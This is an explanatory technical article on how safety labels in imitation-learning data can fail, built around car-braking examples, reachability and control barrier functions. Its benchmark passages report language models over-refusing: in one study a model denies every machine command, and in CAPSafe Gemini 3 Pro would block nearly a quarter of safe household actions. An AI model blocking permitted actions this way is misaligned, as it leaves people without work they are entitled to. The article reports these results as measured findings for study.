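# Safe actions in learned control policies: how training data labels safety, and why labelled safety can fail in the real world

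## What does a learned control policy learn from?

A control policy is a rule that determines what a machine does next based on what it observes. Engineers can write such a rule by hand for a thermostat, but a car in traffic, a robot arm in a kitchen or a software agent in a web browser meets too many situations for that, so developers often fit the rule to data instead. Much of the data consists of examples of someone competent performing the task. A computer records each situation and what the person did in it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it does roughly the same.

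Training a policy to copy recorded demonstrations is called imitation learning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, counts cars that steered from camera images among its earliest and most influential applications. It appeals partly because it seems safer than the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that trying out actions can be costly or unsafe, and that a machine can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody wanted. Learning from a careful driver's demonstrations seems to avoid both problems. But a policy can be unsafe even if every action it learned from was safe, as a very small example shows.

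### A car and a wall

When a car is driving straight at a wall, its *state* is the set of facts that affect what happens next, here its distance to the wall and its speed. The *action* is how hard the car brakes, in metres per second squared (m/s²). The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The car's dynamics imply, for example, that braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops it after $v^2/2a$ metres. The learning algorithm usually has no access to $f$. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) assume this explicitly in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, where the learner gets recordings of the system in motion but not the equations.

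A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps the state to an action. In practice it receives an *observation*, which may include only part of the state. For example, a camera might show the distance to the wall but not the ice on the road.

A model cannot reliably judge whether a command is safe if its input omits a fact that safety depends on, and including that fact does not guarantee a correct decision. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives an example from industrial machinery, in which an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is fine when the machine's protective light beam is clear, but it breaks a safety rule when the beam is blocked. The words are identical in both cases, so a fixed rule that reads only the words must get one of them wrong. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs and asked four language models to allow or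 deny each command. From the text alone, one model allowed everything and another denied everything, so neither got any pair right. When the prompt also contained the safety rules and the machine's state, the best model solved 13 pairs and the worst still solved none.

The *expert* is the person or system the policy learns to copy. It may be a person with a joystick, but Santana also allows for a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt at the task. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, in which each action affects the states that follow.

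Suppose the expert approaches the wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h), holds that speed until the wall is 40 m away, then brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and stops with 2.5 m to spare. Three moments from that trajectory make a toy dataset:

| Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Expert's braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 3 |

### Copying the expert

The simplest way to learn from such a table is *behaviour cloning*, which treats each row as a question with a known answer. The state is the question and the expert's action is the answer. Gammelli and colleagues break the method into four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (often a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$), choose a loss that measures the discrepancy between the policy's action and the expert's, and adjust $\theta$ to make the loss small. With $M$ recorded pairs $(s_j,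 a_j)$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big).$$

For a continuous action such as braking, the usual loss $\ell$ is the squared error, $(a_j - \pi_\theta(s_j))^2$. When the policy picks from a short list of actions, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's choice. In both cases, Santana notes, the method first splits the trajectories into separate state-action pairs, which loses the order of events.

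This formula does not include harm, so an error that causes a crash can add the same loss as one that doesn't. For example, two cloned policies might match the expert on the first and third rows of the table but differ on the second, where one brakes at 2 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². Both are off by 1 on one row in three, so both have an average loss of one third. But a car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 56 m to stop, so it would hit the wall 40 m away. At 4 m/s², it would stop in 28 m.

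### The next input depends on the last action

So far this looks like ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train image classifiers. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. The standard theory relies on this, because it assumes that training and test examples are all drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

A policy breaks the assumption because its actions help to determine its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the consequence in two expressions. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert and let $d_\pi$ be the mix of states that arises, averaged over the length of the task, when policy $\pi$ is the one acting. Behaviour cloning minimises

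$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s, \pi)],$$

the expected loss over the states that the expert visits. What a developer wants to be small is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s, \pi)],$$

the expected loss over the states that the policy itself visits. Only the subscript has changed. Nobody can compute the second quantity from the recordings, because $d_\pi$ depends on the unknown dynamics. The way to estimate it is to run the policy and see where it goes, which for a car means letting it drive.

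In the toy example, if the policy brakes at 2 m/s² from the 40-metre mark, the car is doing 11.4 m/s when the wall is 16 m away, whereas the expert's car was doing 9 m/s. Stopping in time now requires braking at slightly more than 4 m/s². The table has no row for 16 m at 11.4 m/s. Its closest row pairs 16 m with braking at 3 m/s², and a policy that follows that row hits the wall at nearly 6 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² would have been correct at the expert's speed. This growth of small copying errors is called compounding error.

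The *training distribution* is the mix of states from which the training examples came. An *out-of-distribution state* is one that is very rare or absent in that mix, as 16 m at 11.4 m/s is here. Such a state is not necessarily dangerous. A car approaching the wall at walking pace from 30 m away is also outside the toy dataset, but it is in no danger.

Both expressions above measure disagreement with the expert. Ross and colleagues distinguish this from the real cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $C(s,a)$. The distinction matters for safety because the learner may never observe the real cost, and imitation uses agreement with the expert as a stand-in.

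### What a label attaches to

Each row of the toy dataset is a *demonstration*, a record of one action that the expert found acceptable in one state. The dataset has no "safe" column. A learner can infer from the second row that braking at 3 m/s² was acceptable, but not whether 2 m/s² would have been too little or the expert simply preferred 3. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies this situation. Its learner receives trajectories in which the task was performed safely, together with the rewards, but has no access to the constraints the expert respected or the penalties for breaking them. It has to infer the constraints from behaviour that satisfied them.

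*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists several forms that expert data can take, including sequences of states with no actions, as in a video of someone else driving.

A *safety label* is an explicit mark in the training data of whether something is safe, or how safe it is. A label on a state might mark "40 m away at 15 m/s" as safe, whatever the car does next. A label on an action might mark braking at 1 m/s² as unsafe, but only for a given state, since the same braking is harmless at 200 m. Whether a typed command is safe also depends on the state, as in the light-beam example.

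Labels on whole trajectories are often the easiest to collect, because a person can watch a run and accept or reject it without stating the rule. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole, but it is not acceptable at high speed on a clear road, and no fixed limit on time out of lane distinguishes the two cases. But a rejection does not show which action was at fault. If a run was still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the first violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40, and the labels do not locate it more precisely. A run that ends in the wall may well begin with the first row of the toy dataset, as the expert's successful run did, so marking every action in the failed run as unsafe would wrongly include that row.

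The same difficulty arises with agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. According to *StepSafe* (2026), public benchmarks for monitoring agents give one label per trajectory, whereas a monitor has to decide at every step. *StepSafe* therefore uses another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to read each unsafe trajectory in full and mark the first visible sign of trouble, a later boundary, and the last action at which someone could still have prevented the harm. The training target is "continue" before the first sign, "ask" from there to the boundary, and "stop" from the boundary to that last action. The labelling model assigns these labels with knowledge of how the trajectory ended, which a monitor in use does not have.

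### Three places where safety can be lost

*Labelled safety* is what a label records about an action, given the labeller's definition of safety, information and time horizon. *Real-world safety* is whether the action avoids harm when the deployed policy takes it. Labelled safety can fail to produce real-world safety at three points.

A safety label can be correct by its own definition and still be useless. If a labeller marks a state as safe whenever the car is not touching the wall, a car doing 100 km/h at 2 m from the wall counts as safe, even though no action can prevent a crash. A textbook section titled *The region of inevitable collision* uses this example. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a definition disagrees with one that considers whether a collision can still be avoided. They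 sampled 12,000 states of a simulated vehicle near an obstacle and labelled each one twice. The first label recorded only whether the vehicle was outside the obstacle. The second recorded whether at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds, would avoid a collision. Of the states that passed the first test, 2.60% failed the second. The share rose from 0.34% below 1 m/s to 4.37% above 4 m/s, so the simpler definition was wrong most often at high speeds, where a crash would be worst.

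Even when the definition of safety is sound, the label on a particular example can be wrong. This is a real risk when the expert supplied only safe examples and a program has to choose which others to label unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares several ways of doing this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. One method, iDBF, produces unsafe examples by applying actions to the states the expert visited. Where those states lie close together, the examples it produces are very close to safe ones, and many are wrongly labelled unsafe. Another, ROCBF, labels as unsafe only the states at the edge of the region the expert covered. The paper's own method, which first infers the constraint the expert was obeying, came closest to the true labels. The comparison was made by eye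 on a system simple enough to plot, and most real tasks have no true labels to compare against.

The third place is the learned policy. Even if the definition is right and every label is true, the policy may act differently from the expert, as the one that braked at 2 m/s² did. Santana lists ordinary causes: a network too small to represent what the expert does, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delays between command and movement, and an environment in which the same action does not always have the same effect. Simchowitz and colleagues separate a policy's error on the expert's states from its error in execution, when its own actions determine which states it reaches.

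The usual check on a cloned policy is to test how well it predicts expert recordings held back from training. This measures error only on the expert's states. A faulty definition or a systematic labelling mistake will not show up in the score, because the held-back recordings contain the same fault as the training recordings.

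## When is an action safe?

A safety label depends on how safety is defined, but Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, find no general consensus on what makes an imitation-learned policy safe. An action may count as safe if it does no harm in the next state, if the system can still recover afterwards, if the risk of harm stays below a limit, or if it obeys a rule or is no worse than a careful expert's action. For a car approaching a wall, these four definitions can produce four different sets of labels.

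### No harm in the next state

The simplest definition covers a single step. Someone specifies a *failure set*, the states that count as harm, such as every state in which the car touches the wall. An action is safe if the next state is outside this set.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs at least 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The wall is 45 m away, and the policy picks a new action every half-second. If the car coasts, it covers 10 m in the next half-second and hits nothing, so coasting is safe by this definition. But the car then has only 35 m left to stop, so a crash is certain. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

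The next labels are no better. Coasting from 35 m, 25 m or 15 m is also labelled safe, because the car is still clear of the wall half a second later. Coasting first fails the test 5 m from the wall, where even full braking would end in a crash.

Checking more steps ahead helps a controller avoid crashes. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a controller on a similar braking problem, with maximum braking of 10 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s. The controller braked as little as it could while keeping its predicted path clear of the obstacle for a set number of steps. With a short look-ahead, it crashed from some starting states in which a crash was still avoidable. With ten steps, it stayed safe from almost every state where that was possible. The number of steps needed depends on the problem. For example, a faster car needs a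 longer look-ahead because it takes longer to stop.

### The system can still recover

The *safe set*, also called the viability kernel, contains the states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the system out of the failure set forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes it from the larger set of states that currently satisfy the safety constraints. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), the acceptable state-action pairs are those that lead into the safe set.

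This matters beyond cars. For example, if a robot lifting an open bag of sweets yanks the bottom up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none has left the bag yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this case to explain Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

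The method starts with a margin $\ell(s)$, a number that is negative inside the failure set. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. With $f$ as the dynamics, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The maximum selects the best next action, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin met along the way. $V(s)$ is therefore the worst margin over time when every later action is the best one available. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. The corresponding value of a single action is

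$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\; V\big(f(s,a)\big)\big\},$$

and the action is safe if $Q(s,a)$ is at least zero. In practice a designer may want some room for error. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), for example, accepts an action only if $Q(s,a)$ exceeds a set threshold.

The car's best continuation is full braking, so at distance $d$ and speed $v$ its value is $V = d - v^2/10$. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the value is 45 − 40 = 5, so the car can stop 5 m short of the wall. After half a second of coasting, the value is 35 − 40 = −5. The value of coasting is the smaller of the current distance, 45, and the value after coasting, −5, so coasting is unsafe. Full braking has a value of 5, so it is safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe actions is braking at about 2.4 m/s², and any gentler braking in this half-second makes the crash unavoidable.

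Unlike walls, other drivers move, so whether an action is safe can depend on what they do next. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, therefore count an action as safe only if some later policy would avoid a collision whatever other road users do. This definition protects against a driver who brakes without warning, but it also rules out actions that would be dangerous only if others behaved in a very unlikely way.

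### Who acts next

The recovery definition assumes the best possible continuation. A deployed policy may not provide it.

Suppose the car brakes at 3 m/s² for the first half-second. It is then 35.4 m from the wall and moving at 18.5 m/s. An expert who now brakes at the full 5 m/s² stops after 34.2 m, with 1.2 m to spare. A learned copy of the expert that brakes 10% too softly, at 4.5 m/s², needs 38.0 m to stop and hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s (18 km/h). A copy that brakes at the full rate but starts a tenth of a second late also crashes, because it travels 1.85 m before braking, which is more than the 1.2 m margin.

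So braking at 3 m/s² was safe with the expert in control and unsafe with the copy. At 45 m, the copy could still have stopped in time by braking at 4.5 m/s² from the start, which would have taken 44.4 m. Because the copy braked more softly than the expert, it had fewer safe actions.

To judge an action for a particular policy $\pi$, the calculation has to use that policy's next action instead of the best one:

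$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; V^{\pi}\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big)\Big\}.$$

The states where $V^{\pi}$ is at least zero form the policy's own safe set. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that this set always lies inside the full safe set and is generally smaller. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it the policy's "safe working area". It can change with the policy even when the car and the road stay the same. In the braking experiments by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had a small safe set after 10 training iterations and crashed from high-speed states. By iteration 10,000, its safe set covered nearly all the states from which stopping was possible.

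*TAIL-Safe* (2026) scores an action by the smallest safety margin that follows if the learned policy stays in control. The score comes from a model fitted to data, so a positive score is evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead describes filters that count a state as recoverable if a predefined backup policy can keep the vehicle safe starting from that state. That label is valid only if the vehicle hands control to the backup policy.

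An action's safety depends on the actions that follow it, which is a problem for imitation learning in particular. A successful demonstration shows that an action was safe when the expert also chose the later actions. A deployed policy copies the action but chooses the later actions itself.

### A limit on risk

The calculations so far treat the braking rate as known. Suppose instead that the road is wet in one approach out of fifty, and the car can then brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m on the wet road, so even immediate full braking from 45 m fails 2% of the time. Under a risk-based definition, full braking is unsafe if the allowed failure rate is 1% and safe if it is 5%.

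Researchers write such limits in two main ways. One restricts the probability of entering the failure set $\mathcal{F}$ at any time during a run of length $T$:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta.$$

The other assigns a cost $c$ to each step and restricts the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the limits, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later costs less weight. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a learning problem in which the policy must earn as much reward as it can while obeying a cost limit of this kind. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the formulation is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, which reinforcement learning already handles. The formulation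 also suits harms that build up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. No single stretch of road empties the battery, so the natural constraint is a limit on total energy use.

A limit on the probability of failure and a limit on expected cost can lead to opposite choices between two policies. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1, and both count as failures. One policy crashes in 1% of runs, for an expected cost of 1, and another scrapes something in 20% of runs, for an expected cost of 0.2. Only the first policy is acceptable if the probability of failure must stay below 5%, and only the second is if the expected cost must stay below 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable choice of cost can make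 a cost limit enforce a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent in general.

Both formulas apply to a whole policy, averaged over its runs. A policy can meet them by being very careful in most runs and reckless in a few, and neither formula determines which of its actions to label "unsafe". One way to label each action is to estimate its risk. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) defines an action as safe if its risk, given everything observed so far, is at or below a threshold. But small risks add up over a run. If each action independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, a run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of causing harm, even though every action meets a 1% threshold.

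### Rules and careful experts

An action can also count as safe because it follows a rule. Compliance is easy to check, but it does not prevent every crash. At 72 km/h, the coasting car stays within an 80 km/h speed limit and still hits the wall.

The alternative is to compare the action with what a careful expert would have done. Behaviour cloning implicitly relies on this standard, which is most useful when harm is unavoidable. Suppose a lorry sheds its load 35 m ahead of a car doing 20 m/s. No action prevents a collision, so under the recovery definition every action is unsafe, including full braking, which cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to 7 m/s. A careful driver could do no better, so full braking is acceptable by the expert standard. $Q$ is also higher for full braking (−5) than for coasting another half-second (−15), but a dataset that stores only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't record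 that difference.

The table compares the labels for four actions, each lasting half a second at 20 m/s. The road is dry for the recovery column and wet in one approach out of fifty for the risk column. Full braking follows each action, and a careful expert in any of these positions would brake fully at once.

| Distance and action | No harm in next state | Recovery possible | Crash risk at most 1% | No worse than careful expert |
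|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m, coast | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 45 m, brake at 3 m/s² | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 45 m, brake at 5 m/s² | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 35 m, brake at 5 m/s² | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Raising the risk limit to 5% would change the label for both kinds of braking from 45 m.

### The same action in different surroundings

Wiping a stove burner with a cloth is safe if the burner is cold and a fire hazard if it is hot. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for household robots from such pairs. The researchers wrote 41 hazard rules, each linking an action to certain objects and to the properties, such as temperature or material, that make the action dangerous. A program then copied descriptions of simulated homes and edited those properties to produce safe and unsafe versions. This gave 732,370 action-environment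 pairs, from which the researchers selected 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples that differed as much as possible.

Nine language models classified each pair as safe or unsafe. The models received a full written description of the surroundings, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image. The most accurate, Qwen3-32B, was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 77.3% of the safe ones, so it would have stopped a robot from taking nearly a quarter of the safe actions in the test.

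Judging single actions was easier than planning a safe sequence of them. The benchmark also contains 243 longer tasks, such as boiling a potato, with an average of 12 potential hazards each. Although Qwen3-32B was the best at judging single actions, only about half of its plans avoided every hazard, even when it was given examples of safe plans. Gemini 3 Pro did best. After it reviewed its own drafts, its plans were both successful and safe in 78% of tasks. None of the nine models is newer than 2025, so current models could probably score higher.

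*CAPSafe* labels actions by rules, so its labels are sometimes stricter than labels based on outcomes. It labels putting a metal spoon in a microwave as a severe hazard based only on the spoon's material. If the microwave is off, the next state is harmless and the robot can take the spoon out again, so the action would be safe under both the next-state and the recovery definitions. The rule makes sense if the robot can't be sure whether someone will start the microwave.

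### Who decides what counts as harm

Nakamura and colleagues leave it to a domain expert to decide what belongs in the failure set; the mathematics does not determine this. When harm is hard to express as a distance, as with spilled sweets, they train a classifier on images that people or programs have labelled as safe or unsafe. The definition of harm then depends on who or what labelled the images.

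Reasonable people may also disagree about which actions are safe. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a spilled jar of liquid is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. Their definition, which they call an execution guarantee, concerns whether the policy performs its task as well as it can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also counts mission failure among the losses that safety should prevent, along with injury, property damage and pollution. Under a definition this broad, a robot that stops and does nothing may be unsafe.

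Farag and colleagues chose their 41 hazards from earlier research, brainstorming and suggestions from language models. The list includes pouring alcohol on a houseplant and shutting a wet towel in a drawer. To rate severity, they averaged scores from two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Three people from their own organisation then compared 30 pairs of hazards, and the majority agreed with the models' ordering in 28. This gives the ordering some support, but the sample was small and the comparison did not test whether each item should count as a hazard. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated homes mainly reflect European and North American habits.

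Governments partly decide what counts as safe for cars on public roads. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) summarises their aim as "no unreasonable risk". Britain's draft safety principles cover both conduct and outcomes, including obeying traffic rules, behaving predictably, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Someone labelling training data still has to turn phrases like these into numbers, such as how many metres from a pedestrian the car must start to brake.

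### What each definition costs

The next-state definition requires predicting only one step ahead and takes almost no computation. It rules out few actions, so it rarely interferes with the task, but it also counts the coasting car as safe.

The recovery definition takes much more computation to apply. The standard exact method divides the state space into a grid, and Yang and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 cells, while a system with six variables has a trillion. The method also needs a model of the dynamics, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that a reliable one is hard to build from the limited and noisy data available in most imitation learning.

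One shortcut is to test a few fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop. The action is safe if one of them works. The method is cautious because it rejects an action when every tested manoeuvre fails, even though an untested one might have worked. Geiger and Straehle use this approach and extend the result from the tested actions to similar ones nearby. Nakamura and colleagues instead learn both the dynamics and the value function from recordings, so they don't need equations. But even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data behind the learned model.

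Approximations can also be far too cautious. Yang and colleagues tested a control barrier function, a formula that approximates the exact safe set. It required the car to stay at least $kv^2$ from the obstacle, where $v$ is the car's speed. For their car, $k = 0.05$ matches the true stopping distance. With $k = 0.5$, the formula requires 200 m at 20 m/s, although the car could stop in 20 m, so the controller slowed down long before it had to.

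Developers can apply a risk limit without equations for the dynamics by running the policy many times to estimate the risk. Mestres and colleagues estimate risk this way, and the error in their safety bound shrinks as the number of runs grows. But rare failures take many runs to rule out. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If some of those runs take place on a real road, the developer has to accept the risk while still measuring it.

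Checking a rule takes little computation and no model of the dynamics, if the system can observe the facts the rule depends on. The rule's author decides how cautious it is. Comparing an action with a careful expert's requires knowing what the expert would do in the same state, and recordings show this only for states like those the expert visited.

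## How do demonstrations and simulators produce safety labels?

Most safety labels are by-products of a recording or a calculation. Few training sets contain a separate judgement on every action, because someone would have to make each one. When an expert finishes a task without an accident, the developer treats the recorded actions as safe. A program can also score the outcome that a simulator predicts for an action.

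### Whatever did not end in a crash

In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) call a recorded example safe if the system was outside the failure set at the time, for instance because it kept a minimum distance from other vehicles. They note that such data are easy to get because almost every car manufacturer records its test drives.

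A label of this kind records only the outcome, so a careful action and a lucky one can get the same label. Suppose fifty drivers approach the wall at 20 m/s. From 45 m away, each brakes at only 3 m/s² for half a second, then as hard as the road allows. One driver meets a wet road and crashes, and the other forty-nine stop with 1.2 m to spare. If a developer removes the crash to keep only examples of good driving, the dataset holds 49 successful examples of the same late braking and no evidence of its 2% risk. A stop 1.2 m from the wall also gets the same label as a stop 20 m from it.

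One remedy is an expert with a built-in safety margin. In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) replaced the human expert with a control program that has access to the true state and leaves room for errors by the policy trained to imitate it. They proved that the policy stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe region if the demonstrations include a state close to every point on the region's boundary, the policy reproduces the program's actions accurately in the demonstrated states, and its actions don't change abruptly between neighbouring states. The enlargement shrinks as the margin grows, the demonstrated states get denser or the policy gets more accurate. In simulation, the approach worked for an inverted pendulum and a car on a track, both controlled from camera images.

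A developer who needs a car to stay 2 m from a wall would therefore train it to keep a larger distance. But the expert program can't demonstrate anything without a formula for the safe region, and many systems have no known formula.

### Learning a barrier from safe examples

Cosner and colleagues' expert relies on a formula called a control barrier function, $h(s)$, which is zero or positive in the states where the system should stay and negative outside them. For the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², the recovery value $d - v^2/10$ can serve as $h$.

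The controller also has to stop $h$ from falling too quickly. If $F(s,a)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $a$, the barrier inequality is

$$\max_{a} \; \nabla h(s) \cdot F(s,a) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

The left side is the highest rate of change in $h$ that any available action can achieve. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ may fall while it is large but not once it reaches zero. The controller then chooses only from actions for which the rate of change in $h$ meets this bound.

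Take $\alpha(h) = h$, with time in seconds. At 45 m and 20 m/s, $h$ is 5 m, so it may fall by at most 5 m per second. Coasting would make it fall by 20 m per second, so the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. At 60 m and the same speed, $h$ is 20 m and the car may still coast.

Anyone who knows the car's brakes can write this $h$ by hand. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how to learn $h$ for systems where that is difficult. They need the equations of motion and a set of safe state-action pairs, but no examples of failure. The method works as follows:

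1. Draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every expert state. Together the balls make up the region that the data cover, which must not overlap the failure set.
2. Wrap a layer around this region and pick sample states inside the layer, on a grid or at random. The expert never visited these states, and they come with no actions.
3. Fit a function with $h(s_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the expert states and $h(s_j) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the layer states, where both margins are positive numbers.
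4. Require the expert's own action in each recorded state to satisfy the barrier inequality, with a further margin to spare.

A smooth function can only fall from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ over some distance. Robey and colleagues therefore don't require the function to be positive at expert states close to the layer, so the learned safe set may exclude some states that the expert visited safely.

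The paper labels a state "unsafe" when there is no data for it, although nobody has seen the system fail there. In its two-dimensional example, failure means that either coordinate exceeds 1. The demonstrations cover a ring around the origin, from a radius of about 0.13 to 0.47, and the "unsafe" samples lie on two circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.5. Neither circle touches the failure set, so every "unsafe" label in the experiment is wrong as a statement about danger. The inner circle is at least 0.9 away from failure.

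The false labels are meant to keep the controller in the region that the expert covered, because the proof of safety holds only there. If $h$ is negative everywhere in the layer, a controller that keeps $h$ at or above zero can't leave that region. However, the controller also stays out of harmless places. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that adding "artificial" unsafe samples to a clearly safe region may seem odd. They show that a region needs no such samples if the system would have to cross the learned safe set to get from there to a failure.

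They used this in a simulation of two aircraft that had to stay a minimum distance apart. The unsafe samples were pairs of aircraft closer than 1.1 times that distance. Most of these pairs were already closer than the minimum, so "unsafe" mostly meant failure in this experiment.

### How many samples the proof needs

The layer contains infinitely many states, and the method tests only some of them, so $h$ could rise above zero in between. To rule this out, Robey and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $L_h$, an upper limit on how steeply $h$ can change with distance. If every state in the layer is within $\bar\epsilon$ of a sample, it is enough that

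$$\bar\epsilon < \frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h}.$$

At the nearest sample, $h$ is at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$. Over a distance of $\bar\epsilon$, $h$ can rise by at most $L_h\bar\epsilon$, which is less than $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$, so $h$ is still negative. In the two-dimensional example, the margin was 0.3 and the spacing was 0.0333, so the proof works if the slope of $h$ stays below about 9.

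The number of samples grows roughly as $(r/\bar\epsilon)^n$, where $r$ is the width of the region and $n$ the number of state variables. A region of width 1 at that spacing needs about 30 samples per variable, or about 900 samples for two variables, 27,000 for three and 729 million for six. Demonstrations help by confining sampling to the part of the state space that matters for the task, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

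Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem in the two-dimensional example, but for the aircraft problem, which has six variables, they relied on simulated flights. They learned one barrier function from a control program's flights and another from the flights of people who steered both aircraft in a web-based simulator. Both functions kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, which is encouraging evidence but weaker than the proof for the two-dimensional example.

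The barrier inequality also affects which demonstrations are useful. Since the expert's actions have to satisfy it, the expert should show how to move away from danger. A driver who never gets near the wall doesn't show how to steer away from it.

Lindemann and colleagues extended the approach to systems with imperfectly known dynamics and camera input. Their method, ROCBF, uses the edge of the expert's region in place of a sampled layer. When *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* applied ROCBF to the inverted pendulum, the boundary-finding step wrongly marked states near the target position as unsafe.

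### Inferring what the expert avoided

Inverse constraint learning tries to infer unstated safety rules by comparing what an expert did with what someone indifferent to safety would have done. For example, a driver who hangs back from the car in front on an otherwise empty motorway is avoiding something, even if nobody has defined tailgating. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a reference controller for this comparison, a program that pursues the goal and ignores hazards. The method also needs the system's dynamics and a set of safe demonstrations.

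In the first round, a simulated policy follows the reference controller without any constraint and produces trajectories. A neural network then learns to distinguish expert states from simulated ones, with a target score of −1 for states from the expert and +1 for states from the simulated policy. In the next round, the simulated policy avoids states with high scores, and the network learns to distinguish its new trajectories from the expert's. After several rounds, the researchers simulate fresh trajectories with the reference controller and label each state "unsafe" if its score is at or above a threshold $\delta$. They then use these labels to train the barrier function.

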